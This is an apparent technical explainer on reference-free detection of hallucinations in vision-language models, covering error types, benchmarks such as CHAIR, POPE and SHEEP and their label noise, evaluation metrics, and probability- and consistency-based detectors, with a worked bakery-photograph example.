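# Detecting hallucinations in vision-language models without reference captions

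## What is a hallucinated image description, and what does it mean to detect one without a reference?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a caption or the answer to a question. These models sometimes describe things that the image does not show. Researchers call such text a hallucination, and a detector is any method that scores how likely a piece of text is to be one. The simplest check is to compare the text with a correct caption written by a person. Outside a test set, such a caption usually doesn't exist, so a detector has to work from the image, the text, or the numbers the model computed while writing.

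A photograph of a bakery shows a three-legged dog lying on the pavement, a red bicycle leaning against the wall, two loaves in the window, and no people. A model writes: "A dog with three legs lies on the pavement outside a bakery. A green bicycle leans against the wall. Four loaves are on display in the window. A woman sits by the door." The description adds a woman who isn't in the photograph and gets the bicycle's colour and the number of loaves wrong. A good detector flags these errors but not the dog's three legs, which are unusual but correctly described.

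### What counts as a hallucination

In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues define a hallucination as content that the image contradicts or does not support. Their dataset, SHEEP, holds 20,000 labelled responses in four languages, and some of its photographs show real but odd things such as three-legged cats. Under their definition, leaving out a bicycle that appears in the photograph does not count as a hallucination. Adding that a pictured bakery opened in 1923 does count, even if it is true, because nobody could confirm it from the photograph. Hedged wording such as "it looks like" does not count. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), by a team that built a detector for this data, collects cases where the annotators marked correct elaboration and correct world knowledge as errors.

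*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) separates the parts of an answer that describe the image from the parts that interpret it, and checks only the descriptive parts. For example, it would not score a remark that a dog is probably waiting for its owner.

Most schemes distinguish some version of the following types.

| Type | The error | In the bakery photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The text names something absent | A woman by the door |
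| Attribute | The object is there, with a wrong property | A green bicycle |
| Relation | The objects are right, their arrangement or interaction is wrong | The dog lies inside the bakery |
| Count | The number is wrong | Four loaves |
| Misread text | The text misquotes writing in the image | A sign saying "Bread" becomes "Beard" |

Papers classify hallucinations differently. The survey *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) treats wrong counts as attribute errors, while *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) treats them as object errors. SHEEP has separate labels for miscounting and misread text, and labels most of the rest as "invention" (the thing is not in the image) or "mischaracterization" (it is there, but the text describes it wrongly). In the English training data, according to *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), mischaracterization makes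 up 44.1% of the labelled stretches of text and invention 40.4%. A detector that finds only absent objects would therefore miss more than half of the errors in that set.

Schemes also differ in which words they mark as wrong. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset with labels on individual tokens, marks one word when an object is absent, but marks both the colour and the object when a colour is wrong. In "green bicycle", both words would count as hallucinated even if the bicycle is real and only its colour is wrong.

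### How the model produces its text

*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes how LLaVA 1.5, an open model that appears in much of this research, processes a photograph. The system crops the photograph to a square and cuts it into 576 patches. An image encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A small adapter network then converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the form that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens before the user's prompt, which the model has also split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turned into vectors.

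Newer models often compress the image more. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an 896-by-896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and then averages them down to 256 image tokens, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. Each image token then covers 56 by 56 pixels, which may contain several small objects. The Qwen3-VL models merge each two-by-two group of features into one image token and use more tokens for larger images, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

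Image tokens and text tokens pass through the same stack of layers. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token, the hidden state, and updates it by addition:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward part transforms each position separately. For each token, attention computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds in a weighted blend of their vectors. This is how information from an image patch reaches a word. Because the image comes first in the sequence, every new word can draw on all the image tokens and on every word the model has already written.

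After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score, a logit, for each entry in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The model takes the most probable token or samples one, appends it to the text and runs the loop again. The probability of a whole description is then a product of conditional probabilities, which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives for language models in general. With an image it becomes:

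P(description | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | t₁, image, prompt) × …

Here t₁ is the first token, t₂ the second, and so on. No step in the loop compares a finished word with the image.

Image tokens carry usable information about where objects are. Neo and colleagues replaced selected image tokens with an average vector and asked LLaVA to describe the picture again. When they replaced the tokens covering an object and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of cases. The experiment used simple pictures with one small target object, so the result probably overstates how well the model localises objects in crowded scenes.

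### Why a model names things that are not there

One explanation is the language prior, the model's expectation of what text comes next regardless of what the image shows. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines it as P(y | x), the probability of the output y given the textual context x, without the image. In a description of a bakery with a bench and a doorway, a seated person is a likely next phrase. Neo and colleagues saw this effect in their experiment when models sometimes named an object from its surroundings even after noise had covered it, so the researchers had to exclude such images.

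In a clear case from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 received a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs and produced "seven", the same token it produced with no picture. Ren and colleagues then compared the model's output probabilities with and without the image on POPE, a test that asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The two distributions were much closer when the answer was wrong (a divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20). This fits the idea that the image had less influence on the wrong answers.

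Ren and colleagues' other argument, that LLaVA's image encoder is mostly not at fault, is weaker. They found that on the questions LLaVA got wrong, the encoder alone judged the object's presence correctly 83% of the time. But the precision and recall they also report allow a rough estimate of how those questions divide, if "present" is the positive answer, as is usual on POPE. In about four in five, the object was in the picture and LLaVA missed it. When the object was absent and LLaVA answered yes, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. The 83% figure is therefore weak evidence that the encoder is not at fault for hallucination in the narrow sense.

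Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, argue for a rival explanation of attribute hallucinations, that they come from weak or misleading visual evidence. They asked three models questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" on 10,791 samples where the correct answer was no, once with the real image and once with a blank grey one. A model's leaning towards yes on the blank image barely predicted its errors, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.18. Its leaning on the real image correlated with its errors at 0.76 or more, but this result is less informative because that leaning decides the answer, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Questions about rubber and paper got a wrong yes more than 40% of the time, although the blank image did not tilt the model towards yes for those words.

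Both causes seem to be real, and how much each contributes probably depends on the type of error. A detection method that measures reliance on the language prior has little to detect when the model's own visual signal indicates the wrong material.

### Two meanings of "reference-free"

In its older and wider sense, "reference-free" means that the detector needs no correct caption or answer. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used the term this way for grading captions. Its method uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to turn an image into a vector v and a caption into a vector c. The score is 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The calculation uses no human reference caption, but it depends entirely on an outside model. FaithScore is reference-free in the same sense. It uses ChatGPT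 to break an answer into small facts and another model to test each fact against the image.

Li, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, use the term more strictly, for methods that rely on no external tools. These methods can use only the describing model, the one whose text is being checked. They can examine its probabilities, its hidden states, and its answers when it is asked again. Li and colleagues class FaithScore among the methods that depend on outside models. They exclude such methods because an outside checker requires more computation and has its own limits.

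The strict sense still allows human labels. Li and colleagues include probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, and people have to label the training examples. A detector can also use references only during training. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to imitate a copy of itself that also receives the correct answer. In use, the detector gets only the image, the question and the response.

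A detector may run without a reference, but measuring whether it works always takes labels. Shi and colleagues labelled their benchmark of 9,000 responses by giving two large models the reference answers, asking them to mark the hallucinated words, and having people review the disagreements.

### What a detector returns and what it needs

Detectors differ in the size of the unit they score. Vázquez, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*, describe a competition that asked entrants for a probability for every character and a type of error. HalluWord requires a score for each word. FaithScore checks claims such as "the bicycle is green" and reports the share that pass. Li and colleagues score sentences and whole passages, and CLIPScore gives a single number for a caption. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, estimate the risk of hallucination before the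 model has written anything, so their score cannot identify which words are wrong.

The usefulness of a warning depends on how much text it flags. Suppose a model writes "A green bicycle leans against the wall" and the bicycle is real but not green. Flagging the whole sentence is correct, but a user who discards it also loses the accurate mention of a bicycle. Scoring individual words requires a rule for words that the model may split into several tokens. Shi and colleagues average the token probabilities within a word, whereas Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, use the first token of an object's name.

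The other practical constraint is how much access the detector has to the model that wrote the description. A user who has only the image and the finished text can ask a second model to check one against the other. A detector that has the output probabilities can measure how uncertain the describing model was at each word. Hidden states and attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model and read its internals. Chen and colleagues call a method "black box" if it uses the text or the logits and "white box" if it uses hidden states or attention. Their "black box" label covers two different levels of access, since a commercial service may return text without logits.

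A detection method that needs more access to the model does not always need more computation. Reading internal signals while the model writes adds little computation. Asking the same question several times requires access only to the model's text output, but each repeat is another full run of the model.

A user who cannot access a model's internals can feed its finished text into a different, open model and read that model's internals instead. Several SHROOM-Visions teams did this with text that came mostly from other models or from people, and one of them used a simple probe on an unmodified Qwen3-VL model. The resulting values may not match those of the model that generated the text.

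### How to score a detector

The bakery description contains ten claims, three of them hallucinated. Suppose a detector gives them these scores and flags everything above 0.5.

| Claim | Score | Flagged | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman sits by the door | 0.92 | Yes | Hallucinated |
| The dog has three legs | 0.81 | Yes | Correct |
| There are four loaves | 0.74 | Yes | Hallucinated |
| The dog lies on the pavement | 0.58 | Yes | Correct |
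| The bicycle leans against the wall | 0.44 | No | Correct |
| The bicycle is green | 0.37 | No | Hallucinated |
| There are loaves in the window | 0.30 | No | Correct |
| There is a bakery | 0.21 | No | Correct |
| There is a bicycle | 0.12 | No | Correct |
| There is a dog | 0.05 | No | Correct |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, here 2 of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, 2 of 3, or 67%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 57%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the detector flags, 2 of 7, or 29%. Because this rate is a share of correct items and precision is a share of flagged items, a detector can have a low false-alarm rate and poor precision when hallucinations are rare.

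All four figures depend on the threshold. At 0.35 the detector also catches the green bicycle, so recall rises to 100%, but so does the false-alarm rate, to 43%. At 0.9 it flags only the woman, so precision is 100% and recall is 33%.

A common measure for detectors that mark stretches of text is intersection over union, which is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "green" and the detector marked "green bicycle", the score is 5 ÷ 13, or 38%, even though the detector found the error.

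Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random hallucinated item scores above a random correct one, which is 50% for guessing. The example has 3 hallucinated claims and 7 correct ones, which make 21 pairs. The claim about the woman scores above all seven correct claims, the one about the four loaves above six, and the one about the green bicycle above four, so the AUROC is 17 ÷ 21, or 81%.

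AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each hallucinated item in the ranking. Here those precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average to 72%. Guessing scores the share of hallucinated items, in this case 30%. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, show that the receiver operating characteristic plot can mislead readers when one class is much rarer than the other, as is normal for hallucinated objects. In the captions that Chen and colleagues tested, the guessing level for AUPRC averaged 21.4% across six models.

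An AUPRC is hard to interpret without that baseline. Li and colleagues labelled 500 short descriptions sentence by sentence. Guessing scores 35.7% on the sentences but 83% on whole descriptions, because one wrong sentence is enough for a description to count as hallucinated. One of their probes reached 85.3% on whole descriptions, only about two points better than guessing.

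## How are detectors tested, and can the labels be trusted?

To label test data for detectors, researchers match captions against lists of objects, ask a model questions with known answers, have people mark errors in real output, or deliberately add errors to text. Even a small share of wrong labels can distort a test, because hallucinations are usually rarer than correct statements.

### Matching caption words to known objects

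Many tests take their labels from CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how often captioning models hallucinate. CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a dataset in which people wrote captions and outlined the objects belonging to 80 everyday categories.

CHAIR splits a generated caption into words and turns plurals into singulars. It uses a list of synonyms to map the words to COCO categories, so "player" becomes "person", and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. To list the objects in the photograph, CHAIR combines the outlined objects with those mentioned in the human captions. It counts any category named in the generated caption but missing from this list as hallucinated.

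Rohrbach and colleagues combine the two sources because each is incomplete. COCO outlines dining tables, but people call coffee tables "tables" too. Caption writers also leave out many objects. Using either source alone gave hallucination rates that were too high.

CHAIR has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with a hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

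Later papers use captions of several sentences and count whole captions in the second formula. In one of the original examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench." CHAIR finds a person, a cell phone and a bench. The photograph shows no bench, so CHAIRi is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1.

In the bakery description, CHAIR would identify a dog, a bicycle and a person, and would correctly mark the person as hallucinated. It would not detect that the bicycle has the wrong colour, and it would skip the loaves because bread is not among the 80 categories.

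To test a detector, researchers keep each object's label instead of averaging the labels into a rate. *MetaToken* (2024) labels each object that CHAIR finds as 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is real. The detector then scores the same objects, and researchers compute its AUROC. Chen and colleagues did this with captions for 5,000 COCO photographs, counting only the first mention of each object.

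Rohrbach and colleagues originally tested CHAIR against people's ratings of whole captions, which cannot show whether its labels on individual words are right. On captions for 500 photographs, adding CHAIR to standard caption metrics raised their correlation with the ratings from 0.25–0.28 to 0.28–0.32. This supports using CHAIR as one part of a measure of caption quality.

CHAIR's word matching ignores context, so it counts the "orange" in "an orange bus" as a piece of fruit. Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main results, along with other objects that CHAIR consistently got wrong, and their conclusions also held in separate checks on label noise. In a study that doesn't exclude such words, detectors get credit for flagging a correctly described colour as a hallucination.

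Newer methods drop the fixed list of categories. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract the objects a caption names. It compares them by meaning with the objects in reference captions and in the output of an object detector, then finds the best one-to-one pairing between the two sets. An object with a poor match is probably hallucinated. On COCO captions with hand-marked hallucinations, ALOHa correctly identified 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR. On nocaps, a dataset with objects outside the COCO categories, the gain was 30.8%.

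*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes how OpenCHAIR, also from 2024, starts with captions that mention a wide range of objects and pairs them with pictures from an image generator. According to *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, OpenCHAIR uses a language model instead of CHAIR's synonym list to decide which objects match.

Both methods could check whether the bakery has loaves. But if the reference captions and the object detector all miss a cat under a bench, ALOHa will still treat a correct mention of the cat as a likely hallucination. OpenCHAIR has another weakness, because an image generator may fail to draw something its caption mentions. As Mickus and colleagues point out, ALOHa also detects only errors about objects, so it would not flag the green bicycle.

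### Asking about one object at a time

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids the problem of parsing captions. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, chose 500 COCO photographs with more than three annotated objects and wrote six questions about each, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions ask about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three sampling methods:

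- Random sampling picks any categories missing from the photograph.
- Popular sampling picks the missing categories that are most common in the whole dataset.
- Adversarial sampling picks the missing categories that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

For the bakery photograph, random sampling might produce a question about a giraffe, popular sampling one about a person, and adversarial sampling one about a bench. Each method produces a 3,000-question version of the test, and all three versions share 1,500 questions about objects that are in the photographs. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the original study, answered 88.7% of the random version correctly, 81.4% of the popular version and 74.4% of the adversarial version.

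Li, Du and colleagues proposed POPE partly because CHAIR's results change with the prompt. When they asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions grew by about 40% and its CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. Prompts also affect tests of detectors, because a prompt that produces more hallucinations raises the AUPRC that a detector would get by guessing. AUPRC figures from studies with different prompts are therefore not directly comparable.

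The evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR is weaker than it looks. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIRi across four caption prompts. But LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions in the standard wording. Always answering yes gives an F1 of 66.7% on POPE, and LLaVA's four scores lay between 66.67% and 68.65%, so the small variation mostly reflects its tendency to answer yes.

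POPE originally scored the model that answers the questions. To test a detector, researchers let a model answer, use the answer key to mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the detector gives the wrong answers higher scores. *SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tests a reliability score this way. Its system has a small model answer from the whole image and again after zooming in, and consults a larger model when the first answers are not convincing. The score combines the models' confidence and agreement.

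Other tests reuse the questions but change the ratio of present to absent objects. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE and a similar set of 9,000 items built from Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 object categories. Each VOC photograph supplies one present object and three absent ones. If the task is to detect the absent objects, random guessing gives an AUPRC of 75%.

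A detector that does well on POPE may still do badly on free descriptions, because POPE's questions cover objects that the model might never have mentioned. Li, Du and colleagues checked whether models' yes-or-no answers agree with their captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 and mentioned five. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged only about eight words in the CHAIR tests, so they had few chances to contradict its answers. The check also didn't test whether a detector can locate a wrong word in a paragraph.

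### Mistakes in POPE's answer key

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, and some of these are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled all 500 of POPE's photographs, with two people agreeing on each answer. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% should have been labelled "no" and 13.8% were ambiguous. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli and a kite as an umbrella.

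The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. The wrong ones were mostly cases where annotators had missed something hard to see, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous ones depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

RePOPE corrects the wrong answers and drops the ambiguous questions. This changed the ranking of the 17 models Neuhaus and Hein tested. The table shows five of them, with F1 averaged over the three versions.

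| Model | F1 on POPE | Rank | F1 on RePOPE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% | 4 | 91.1% | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

POPE's old answer key favoured models that readily answer yes. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes to 54.0% of POPE's questions, while InternVL2.5-78B did so for 43.7%. When the 78B model correctly answered that a scooter was not a motorcycle, the old key marked the answer as an error.

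The corrections also change which errors a detector has to find. On the random version, 232 of Ovis2-8B's answers are wrong under the old key. In 210 of them the model said no to an annotated object, which is not a hallucination even if the annotation is right. Under the corrected key, 95 answers are wrong, and in 45 of those the model said yes to an absent object. Hallucinations therefore rise from 9% to 47% of its errors. A detector evaluated with the old key would mostly have been tested on supposed omissions, many of which were correct or ambiguous answers.

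Wrong labels distort results most when models make few mistakes. In the popular version, 2.6% of the "no" labels are wrong, or about 39 of 1,500. Ovis2-8B answered yes to 74 of those 1,500 questions. If those 74 include all 39 questions where annotators missed an object, more than half of the model's apparent hallucinations were correct answers.

RePOPE does not make the test harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions right. If a detector checked Ovis2-8B's answers on the random version, its AUROC would depend on just 95 wrong answers out of 2,774.

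POPE can also run on photographs without human annotations. Li, Du and colleagues used SEEM, a program that finds and labels the objects in an image, to write the answer key. The models ranked in mostly the same order, but MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial version fell from 71.4% to 62.7%. The researchers attribute such gaps to SEEM's finer labelling. Any mistakes SEEM makes would also enter the answer key.

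### Having people mark real output

People can also mark wrong colours, positions and actions in text that a model actually wrote. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, built the M-HalDetect dataset from 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP wrote for 4,000 COCO photographs. Ten annotators, who had reached at least 85% accuracy on example tasks, marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covers interpretation that cannot be checked against the image, although implausible interpretation counts as inaccurate. About 30% of the text was hallucinated.

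Some of the labeling rules add noise. Words that the annotators left unmarked count as accurate, so any error they missed is labeled accurate. Gunjal and colleagues label a sentence inaccurate if any part of it is inaccurate or unsure, so a detector can lose points for accepting a sentence that the annotators could not decide about. All the descriptions also come from one model released in 2023, and newer models may make different mistakes.

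SHEEP, a dataset by Mickus and colleagues, measures how much people agree on such labels. It contains 18,400 outputs from five models and 1,600 human-written answers, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators checked each item and marked the smallest stretch of text that would have to change to make the answer correct. The questions come from two datasets of unusual photographs and misleading questions, so the hallucination rate is probably higher than in everyday use.

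Mickus and colleagues picked half of the model outputs at random. They picked the other half using Gemma 3's predictions of which types of error each output contained, to get a more even mix of types.

| Source of the text | Items | Agreement on whether there is a hallucination | Agreement on its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output, chosen at random | 9,200 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model output, pre-selected by Gemma 3 | 9,200 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
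| Written by people | 1,600 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The figures are versions of Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The last column covers only items in which all annotators saw a hallucination. For the yes-or-no judgement, the formula reduces to:

alpha = 1 − 2 × share of annotator pairs that disagree

An alpha of 0.41 therefore means that two annotators disagreed about 30% of the time on whether an output contained any hallucination, and about 22% of the time for the human-written answers.

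The annotators also disagreed about where an error begins and ends. On the pre-selected outputs, the average intersection over union between two annotators' marks was 0.42, even when they did not have to agree on the type of error. A detector that reaches 0.42 against one annotator's marks agrees with that annotator about as well as a second annotator would. A low overlap score can therefore result from unclear boundaries as well as from a poor detector.

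SHEEP preserves the disagreement by recording the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. A test can then distinguish a phrase marked by one annotator from a phrase marked by all three. A dataset that stores only a majority vote loses that information.

The model also affects agreement. Agreement on whether an output contains a hallucination was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's errors may be subtler, or its answers may contain more claims that are open to interpretation. Either way, the labels for its outputs are less reliable for testing a detector.

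### Writing errors into the text

Researchers can test a detector on errors they have inserted into correct text, because they know exactly where those errors are. Mickus and colleagues describe an early dataset, from 2017, made by replacing single words in correct captions. *HalLoc* inserts wrong objects, attributes, relationships and scenes. Shi and colleagues report that its evaluation set has 15,154 samples. They warn that inserted errors may be distributed differently from a model's own mistakes, so their own benchmark, HalluWord, uses only unedited model responses.

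The difference between native and injected errors probably matters most for detectors that use the describing model's probabilities. A native error is a word that the model itself generated, often because it fitted the text well. An injected word may be very unlikely under the model, and that low probability could make the error easier to detect. A detector that scores well on injected errors might therefore do much worse on native ones.

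The human-written part of SHEEP is meant to make planted errors more realistic. Writers produced 100 answers in each of the four languages, imitating the style of language models and including one type of error per answer. Mickus and colleagues then machine-translated each answer into the other three languages and had people check the translations. The 1,600 items therefore come from only 400 independently written answers.

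Mickus and colleagues conclude that human-written errors are a viable substitute for models' own errors in benchmarks. Their main evidence comes from testing ten vision-language models as detectors in four languages, which gave 40 F1 scores for each source of text. Scores on human-written text correlated with scores on the five models' outputs at between 0.71 and 0.92, while correlations between scores on different models' outputs ranged from 0.66 to 0.83. Human-written text therefore predicted a detector's relative performance about as well as another model's output did. The weakest correlation for human-written text was with Qwen3-VL's output (0.71), with which Gemma 3's output correlated slightly better (0.77).

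The evidence is less favourable on how many errors a detector will catch, because two detectors did worse on randomly chosen model outputs than on human-written text. Gemma 3, used as a judge, assigned an acceptable label to 66% of the human-written items but to only 46–57% of the model outputs, depending on which model wrote them. Mickus and colleagues also adapted HalluShift++, a detector that trains a classifier on internal signals, by running the finished texts through LLaVA-NeXT. It found 85% of the hallucinated tokens in the human-written text and 67% in the model outputs.

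This gap may exist partly because writers were instructed to make mistakes that annotators could discover from the image, which probably also raised agreement between annotators. Models have no such instruction, and some of their errors are hard for anyone to confirm. Human-written errors therefore seem useful for comparing detectors, but testing on them is likely to overstate how well detectors work in practice.

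All ten detectors in the ranking comparison read finished text, so the correlations don't show that human-written errors are a good substitute when a detector uses the describing model's internal signals. Every human-written answer is also supposed to contain an error, so these answers provide little evidence of how often a detector would flag an entirely correct one.

### What each kind of label can establish

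| Labels | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | The detector separates real from absent objects in captions | Other types of error, and objects outside the 80 categories |
| ALOHa and OpenCHAIR | The same for a wider range of objects | Other types of error, and real objects missing from the references |
| POPE and RePOPE | The detector recognises wrong yes-or-no answers about objects | Whether it finds errors in longer text |
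| M-HalDetect and SHEEP's model outputs | The detector finds several types of native error | Performance on other models, and cases where annotators disagree |
| HalLoc | The detector locates planted errors of known types | Performance on native errors |
| SHEEP's human-written answers | One detector that reads finished text is better than another | The share of native errors it would catch, and false alarms on correct answers |

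The most direct evidence of how well a detector works with a particular model is a test on that model's own output, with labels that people have checked. Tests on CHAIR and POPE take less effort and cover far more photographs, but a lead of one or two points on them means little unless it remains after the labels are corrected.

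## Do a model's own probabilities and repeated answers show when it is wrong?

The model that writes a description computes a probability for each token. If it gave the word "green" a probability of only 25% when describing a bicycle, the colour may be wrong. Someone who cannot see the probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both approaches measure the model's uncertainty without a reference caption, but they help only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

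### Scores from token probabilities

The simplest score for a token is its negative log-likelihood:

token score = −log p(token | image, prompt, earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 1 scores 0, and the score rises as the probability falls. Entropy uses the whole distribution at that position, not just the chosen token:

entropy = −Σ p(w) log p(w), summed over every entry w in the vocabulary

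Suppose "green" has a probability of 25%. With natural logarithms, its negative log-likelihood is 1.39. If "red", "blue" and "black" have 25% each, the entropy is also 1.39. If "red" has the other 75% instead, the entropy is 0.56, but the negative log-likelihood of "green" is still 1.39.

Li and colleagues score a sentence by taking either the average or the maximum of its token scores. They call the likelihood versions AvgProb and MaxProb, and the entropy versions AvgEnt and MaxEnt. The table shows AvgProb and MaxProb for two sentences about the bakery photograph, using invented probabilities.

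| Sentence | Token probabilities | AvgProb | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green bicycle leans against the wall (wrong) | 0.90, 0.25, 0.95, 0.80, 0.98, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.27 | 1.39 |
| The dog has three legs (correct) | 0.60, 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.20 |

The average gives the correct sentence the higher risk score, because the wrong sentence has one doubtful word among six confident ones. The maximum gives the wrong sentence the higher score, but only narrowly, because a three-legged dog is also unexpected. Synonyms can also lower the probability of a correct word. If "pavement" and "sidewalk" fit equally well, neither can get more than half of the probability.

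In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) tested how well these next-token probabilities can be used to detect hallucinations. They had LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 describe photographs and kept 350 descriptions that contained at least one hallucination. Annotators wrote four short statements from each description, such as "There is a handbag", and labelled 42.9% of the 1,400 statements as hallucinated.

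For each statement, the researchers took the token probabilities from the matching part of the description and summarised them with features such as the mean and standard deviation. They also ran the description through the model without the image to get a second set of probabilities. They trained simple classifiers on 1,000 statements, tuned them on another 200 and tested them on a further 200. For comparison, they asked LLaVA and PaliGemma, another open vision-language model, whether each statement was correct. The table shows averages over 100 random splits, and the classifier is logistic regression wherever there is more than one input.

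| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities with the image | 60.6% |
| Probabilities with and without the image | 61.5% |
| LLaVA's yes-or-no judgement | 63.2% |
| LLaVA's judgement and probabilities with the image | 65.1% |
| PaliGemma's judgement | 75.7% |
| PaliGemma's judgement and probabilities with the image | 76.1% |
| Both judgements | 77.2% |
| Both judgements and probabilities with the image | 77.1% |

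LLaVA's token probabilities were almost as useful as asking it to check its own statements, and they required almost no extra computation because the model had already produced them. But they were only about 11 points better than guessing, and they added almost nothing once PaliGemma had checked the statement. The probabilities with and without the image had an average rank correlation of 0.74, so much of a token's probability seems to reflect the surrounding text rather than the image.

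### Comparing repeated answers

A detector can also sample several descriptions and check whether they support the original. The idea is that a model will keep mentioning a bicycle it has clearly recognised, while an invented woman by the door may appear in only some of the descriptions. Li and colleagues adapted four checks of this kind from SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method for text-only models. They generated the main description at temperature 0, which makes the model pick the most probable tokens, and ten more at temperature 1, which adds randomness. The checks compare each sentence of the main description with these samples:

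- BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are using vectors for their words. The check finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1.
- The question-answering check writes multiple-choice questions from the main description, then answers them using each sample. The basic score is the share of answers that differ.
- The unigram check counts how often each word occurs across the descriptions. A sentence that contains a rare word gets a high score.
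- The entailment check uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. The score is the average probability of contradiction.

Suppose the main description says "The bicycle is green" and six of the ten samples mention a red bicycle. If the NLI model gives those six a contradiction probability of 0.95 and the other four 0.05, the sentence scores 0.59. The check works less well when a sample doesn't mention the bicycle. Li and colleagues' formula leaves out the "neutral" option and divides the probability between support and contradiction, so the result may be arbitrary.

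The entailment check needs a second model, so it is not reference-free by Li and colleagues' own strict definition. The second model reads only text, so it cannot check the image.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning instead of wording. Their method samples several answers and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

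semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) log p(group)

A simpler version uses each group's share of the answers as its probability, so it also works when only the text is available. Suppose a model answers "What colour is the bicycle?" ten times. Six answers mean green, three mean red and one means black. The semantic entropy is:

−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90

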